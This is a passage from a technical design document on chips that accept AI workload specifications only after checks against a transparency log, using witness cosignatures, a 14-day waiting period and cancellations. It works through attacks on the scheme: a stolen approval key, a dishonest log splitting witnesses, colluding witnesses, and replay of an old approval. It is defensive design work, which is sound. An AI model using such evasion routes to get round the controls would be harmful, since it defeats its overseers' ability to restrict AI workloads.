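8. **Second checkpoint.** The chip verifies the log's signature and three cosignatures on the second checkpoint, and uses another consistency proof to check that this checkpoint extends the first.
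9. **Dates.** It takes the latest date on the first checkpoint and the earliest date on the second. They must be at least 14 days apart. It refuses any cosignature dated zero.
10. **Objections.** It reads every entry added to the log between its stored checkpoint and the second checkpoint. It refuses the manifest if one of them is a cancellation signed with the cancellation key.

The choice of dates in step 9 protects against dishonest witnesses, who might date the first checkpoint too early or the second too late. The chip would ignore such dates in favour of an honest witness's date. One honest witness among the three on each checkpoint is enough to guarantee the full 14 days. The maker should choose mirrors whose operators promise to supply real dates.

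Without step 10, monitors would have two weeks to notice a bad manifest but no way to stop the chip from accepting it. The chip must start reading at its stored checkpoint, not at the first checkpoint in the bundle. Otherwise, a thief whose manifest the authority had cancelled could pick a first checkpoint from after the cancellation, wait 14 days and present a period with no cancellation in it. The chip also remembers any cancellations it finds, in case somebody presents the same manifest later. The entries must produce the second checkpoint's root, so nobody can leave an entry out.

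The cancellation key cannot approve anything. A thief could use it to block updates, but the cancellations would be public. The authority should keep it in a different place from the approval key.

With two checkpoints, the bundle has nine signatures and up to 62 hashes. These take at most 2,560 bytes with Ed25519 or 23,764 with ML-DSA-44, not counting dates and checkpoint texts. The entries for step 10 take far more space, about 446 MB if the log has grown from 900,000 to 1,048,576 entries since the last update and each entry is 3 kB. That fits on a memory stick, and a log used only for AI specifications would grow much more slowly. The common proof format in *proof* has a field for only one checkpoint, so the second would have to go in the field for extra data or in a separate file.

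### An example with dates

The authority logs version 7 on the morning of 1 March 2027, and witnesses A, B and C cosign a checkpoint that includes it. Two weeks later a courier collects a second checkpoint. The table shows the result if the courier does so at about ten o'clock or at noon:

| | First checkpoint, 1 March | Second checkpoint, 15 March, about 10:00 | Second checkpoint, 15 March, noon |
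|---|---|---|---|
| Witness A | 10:00 | 10:03 | 12:00 |
| Witness B | 10:02 | 10:06 | 12:01 |
| Witness C | 10:05 | 10:08 | 12:04 |
| Time the chip uses | 10:05 | 10:03 | 12:00 |
| Result | | Refused, two minutes short | Accepted |

The courier takes the noon checkpoint and reaches the site on 17 March. The chip requires only evidence that version 7 had been public for 14 days by the time the courier left, so it does not use the arrival date.

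Suppose that on 20 March someone finds that version 7 permits a dangerous kind of workload. The authority corrects the mistake and logs version 8 that evening, with the last cosignature at 18:00. A courier could deliver the update the next day if there were no waiting period, but the waiting period means the second checkpoint cannot be earlier than 18:00 on 3 April, so the update arrives on 4 April at the earliest.

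A careful operator would stop the affected work for those 14 extra days. If that meant switching off a whole site with 10,000 accelerators, the operator would lose 3.36 million chip-hours. Publishing the correction also reveals the mistake to anyone who compares version 8 with version 7, so an operator who wanted to exploit the gap would have two weeks' notice of where to find it.

An exception for emergencies would let a thief with the approval key avoid the full wait by calling every forged manifest an emergency. It would also achieve little at an air-gapped site, because a willing operator can stop the work as soon as the authority telephones, and an unwilling one will not load an emergency order. If a willing operator needs the corrected version quickly to resume work, the authority could allow a shorter wait for manifests also signed with the cancellation key, though a thief with both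 keys would benefit from it too.

The cryptographic warning of December 2026 was a different kind of emergency. Suppose a version of this chip used only Ed25519 and could accept new keys through the same ten steps. If the authority had logged replacement keys on 2 December, the chip could have accepted them on 16 December at the earliest. An attacker who could forge Ed25519 signatures could also have forged the dates, and so would not have had to wait.

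Mandatory publication also conflicts with how the companies handled those findings. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government on what to disclose and when, and did not name the affected algorithms. A public manifest that suddenly replaced all keys of one type would have been a strong hint about which algorithms were affected.

### Attack 1: a stolen authority key

A thief has the approval key and signs version 8 with a specification that permits everything. The log and the witnesses are honest.

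If the thief does not log the manifest, the chip refuses it at step 5 because it has no valid inclusion proof. A genuine proof for another manifest also fails, because the chip computes the entry from the thief's own manifest.

The thief can instead log the manifest and wait 14 days, after which steps 1 to 9 pass. Only step 10 can then stop the attack, and only if someone notices the manifest and the authority logs a cancellation before the thief obtains the second checkpoint. The thief may have that checkpoint by the fifteenth day. The authority should easily spot the manifest, because it knows which ones it has signed, but it has to check the log. Fina's unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1 were in public logs for over a year before anyone told Cloudflare.

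The thief can log the manifest again after a cancellation, but the chip will still find the cancellation when it reads the log back to its stored checkpoint. A slightly different manifest would need a new cancellation, so the authority has to keep watching the log until it has replaced the stolen key.

### Attack 2: a dishonest log

A log operator cannot approve a specification, so suppose the attacker controls the log and also has the approval key, but all five witnesses are honest.

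If all five have already cosigned the true tree, they refuse to cosign a false one containing the malicious manifest, so the chip rejects the bundle at step 6.

A better attempt is to split the witnesses, as in the earlier quorum example. The operator shows A and B the true tree, and shows C, D and E a tree with the malicious manifest. The chip gets cosignatures from three honest witnesses on each checkpoint, and all ten steps pass. The authority cannot stop this with a cancellation, because the operator will leave it out of the false tree.

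The attack has to be stopped outside the chip, and mirrors make this much easier. C, D and E each publish a full copy of the false tree for the whole 14 days. A monitor that reads all five mirrors will find the manifest, along with two contradictory checkpoints signed by the log. Even a monitor that reads only the true tree has those 14 days to detect that three witnesses have stopped cosigning it.

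Someone then has to warn the witnesses. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, each witness has a list of the logs it supports, so the witness's operator can remove this log from the list. If C, D or E removes it before day 14, the second checkpoint has only two cosignatures and the chip refuses it at step 8. Warning the witnesses also works if the log operator logs the malicious manifest openly but refuses to log the cancellation.

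This remedy may also end all updates, because the chip stores only one log key and the witnesses no longer cosign that log. A real device would need the key of a spare log run by a different operator.

### Attack 3: a dishonest log with two dishonest witnesses

Now suppose D and E also work for the attacker. They cosign both trees but publish only the true one. The attacker needs one more cosignature on the false tree, so the log operator shows the false tree to C and the true tree to A and B.

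Monitors now see four witnesses cosigning the true tree. Only C is missing, which looks much more like an ordinary fault than three missing witnesses did. Monitors need all five cosignatures to withstand two dishonest witnesses, by the formula given earlier. If they accept four, the attack can succeed, and no step in the chip will stop it.

The waiting period still helps, because D and E cannot shorten it with false dates. C's dates are honest, so the malicious manifest must be in C's public copy for at least 14 days. If one monitor reads that copy and C's operator drops the log in time, the chip refuses the second checkpoint. With three dishonest witnesses, the waiting period no longer protects the chip, because they can invent all the dates.

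An early Sigsum specification gives an example of a quorum rule that always requires one particular witness to sign. If the chip required three cosignatures, including one from B, then B would have seen every tree the chip accepted, and monitors could find every manifest by reading B's copy alone. A government might accept foreign chips more readily if it ran B. But B could block every update, and monitors who relied on B alone would have no protection if B became dishonest.

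### Attack 4: an old approval

The operator has a genuine bundle for version 6, which permits something the authority has since prohibited. If the chip has already accepted version 7, it refuses version 6 at step 4.

If the chip is still on version 5, the result depends on what else it has received. Suppose the authority logged version 6 on 4 January, an operator completed the bundle on 18 January, and the authority cancelled version 6 in May. In June the operator loads the January bundle into a chip whose stored checkpoint is from the previous November. The version number is higher, the proofs are valid, and the bundle's two checkpoints are 14 days apart. Step 10 finds no cancellation because the second checkpoint was made four months before the cancellation.

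No step stops this attack. Step 7 would have stopped it if the chip had accepted any checkpoint from after 18 January, but the operator decides what the chip receives. The steps also can't make the operator replace version 5, which may be even worse. A renewal deadline, described in the previous section, would limit how long the operator could continue.

### If the chip connects once a month

The operator controls the network cable as well as the memory stick, so a chip that connects occasionally should carry out the same ten steps. The connection mainly helps the chip reject old approvals.

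At each connection, the chip can ask for proof that the checkpoint it receives is recent:

1. It generates a random 32-byte number and submits it to the log as an entry.
2. It waits for a checkpoint that includes the entry, with three cosignatures.
3. It verifies the inclusion proof for its number and the consistency proof from its stored checkpoint.
4. It reads the new entries, remembers any cancellations and stores the new checkpoint.

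The checkpoint must be newer than the chip's request, as with the random challenges described earlier. The cosignature format has no field for a number supplied by a device, but this method requires no change to the witnesses' software.

The January bundle would now fail. A chip that connected in June would store a June checkpoint and keep a record of the cancellation from May. The operator could still have loaded version 6 in the days between the cancellation and the next connection.

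New specifications may take longer to arrive, because the 14 days rarely end on the day of a connection. Suppose the chip connects on the fifth of each month:

| Version logged | Time in the log at the next connection | First connection at which the chip can accept it | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 4 days | 5 April | 35 days |
| 20 March | 16 days | 5 April | 16 days |
| 23 March | 13 days | 5 May | 43 days |

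The chip can download version 8 during one connection and keep it inactive until a later checkpoint shows that the wait is over. In an emergency, a courier could bring that checkpoint and the latest log entries before the next connection.

The authority may also want to withdraw a specification that the chip is already using. The chip could respond to a cancellation by returning to a restrictive specification installed at the factory. Whoever held the cancellation key could then switch off every chip that connected. The key's use would be public, but a cancellation would take effect without the 14-day wait that applies to a new specification.
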